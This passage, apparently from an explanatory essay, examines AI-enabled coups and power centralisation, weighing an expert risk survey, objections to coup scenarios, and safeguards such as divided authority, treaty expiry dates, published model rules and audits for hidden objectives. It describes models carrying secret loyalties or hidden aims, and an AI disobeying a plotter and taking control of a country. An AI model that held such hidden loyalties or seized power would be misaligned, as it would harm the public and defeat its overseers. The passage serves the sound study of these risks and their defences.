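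The 18 per cent figure covers more than AI-enabled coups. The risk was called "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", and a financial loss of more than $100 billion, a million deaths or the global collapse of democracy each counted as catastrophic. An expert who expected a few companies to become enormously rich at everyone else's expense could have given a high figure without expecting a coup.

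The experts also disagreed widely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their average estimate runs from 12 to 25 per cent, which implies, if all 80 answered, that individual estimates had a standard deviation of nearly 30 percentage points. Most estimates were therefore probably well below the average of 18 per cent, and a few were far above it. Saeri and colleagues say that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, and that power centralisation is especially hard to estimate because there is no historical record of how often it happens.

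Pragmatic measures reduced the estimated risk from racing by more than half but the risk from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. The comparison is rough because different experts rated the two risks, but their comments suggest that the reductions differ because safety rules can slow a race and still leave its winners in place. One expert wrote that "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits". Another feared that large companies would squeeze out new developers by controlling chips and distribution, and pointed out that the likely measures "target safety, not competition".

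Some of the comments are weaker evidence. One expert argued that power was already centralising because the largest American companies, now mostly AI companies, had roughly quadrupled their share of the S&P 500 in five years, to 38 per cent. The ten largest companies already made up more than a quarter of the index in 2020, so the increase was far smaller, and a high share price does not amount to political control.

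The panel may also have been more worried than AI experts in general. Some participants nominated themselves, and only a fifth of the 826 invitees the researchers could track completed the survey. Among participants who gave a region, 79 per cent were from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The survey is good evidence that many people who study AI risks take power centralisation seriously, but it is a poor guide to how likely centralisation is.

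### Objections to the coup scenario

One reason for scepticism is that military coups hardly ever succeed in rich, long-established democracies. Davidson and colleagues would reply that coups fail there largely because too many people refuse to help, and that AI would make their help less necessary. This is a fair reply, but it means that history can't confirm their view. Wealth, regular elections and respect for the law may also prevent coups, and AI would not quickly remove these.

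Others doubt that machines will soon replace an army. Software can't occupy a parliament, and a country would need years to build enough robots to control its streets. But coup plotters have sometimes succeeded with a small force when the rest of the army stayed out, so they might need AI only to confuse or paralyse everyone else. An elected leader who gradually automated the civil service might not need robots.

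A plotter would also have to trust the AI. Developers still can't reliably keep their models within their instructions, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, and a ruler who dismissed the human guards would have nobody to call on if the AI disobeyed. This should deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead anyway and could lose control of the country to the AI.

### Safeguards and who would enforce them

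Dividing authority is the most familiar safeguard. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose extending constitutional checks and balances to AI systems, which they treat as a fourth centre of power beside the people, the state and businesses. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends, among other things, that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one hidden loyalty can't compromise all of those systems. Dividing authority relies on each party being able to see what the AI is doing and being willing to oppose the others, so two agencies whose heads owe their jobs to the same president offer little protection. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say their proposal presupposes a liberal democracy, so it may be least useful where a ruler has already weakened the courts and the legislature.

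Expiry dates require those in control to seek renewed consent. Under the Forethought plan, the founders would have to replace the interim treaty within five years of achieving AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat began under interim agreements that gave the American member a majority of the votes, and permanent agreements reduced its control in 1973. But the United States could not have used satellites to overpower its partners if the talks had failed. A government that had controlled AGI for five years might refuse to give it up. An expiry date that falls before the decisive capability exists would be safer, because the other parties could still withhold chips, money or staff. They would also have to be willing to use that leverage, and members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up the leverage of an expiry date in 1995 by extending the treaty indefinitely.

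Legislatures and courts could have access to the same AI as the executive. If a president's staff can draft a thousand orders a day, a legislature that relies on human researchers won't be able to examine them all. Shared access would let legislators test the executive's claims and look for abuses. It would be of little use if the executive could switch it off or supply a weaker version, so the legislature would need its own contract, budget and technical staff. It would also need members willing to investigate a president from their own party, and access to AI can't make them willing. Wider access also brings a security risk, since each additional group of users gives thieves and spies another target.

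Published rules for model behaviour could restore some of the refusals that automation removes. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, instructs the model not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The stated rationale is that such attempts used to need the cooperation of many people, who could refuse, and that an AI's refusal could take the place of theirs. Copies of a model would tend to refuse or obey together, unlike human officers, who each decide for themselves. A well-trained model would therefore be a strong barrier, but one successful change to its training could remove that barrier everywhere at once. The model would also have to distinguish illegitimate orders from lawful ones that opponents call illegitimate, and people often disagree about that during a crisis.

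The developer is the main enforcer of such rules, even though those rules may need to restrain its own leaders. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company says it also trains some specialised models that don't fully fit the document. Outsiders would need to test the models that governments and the company's own staff use, as well as the public ones. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, the only one limited to sending the model questions, failed. Auditors therefore have a chance of finding a hidden loyalty if somebody can make the developer give them access to its systems.

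People who refuse orders or report a plot also need protection. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but it defines those risks mainly by deaths and property damage, so a report that a model was secretly loyal to the chief executive might not qualify. A broader law would still depend on courts to reinstate or compensate the employee, and on an authority outside the plot to act on the report. In military projects, secrecy rules can block such reports unless the law names a recipient with clearance, such as a legislative committee. This protection would help most while companies and armies still need many people who could refuse.
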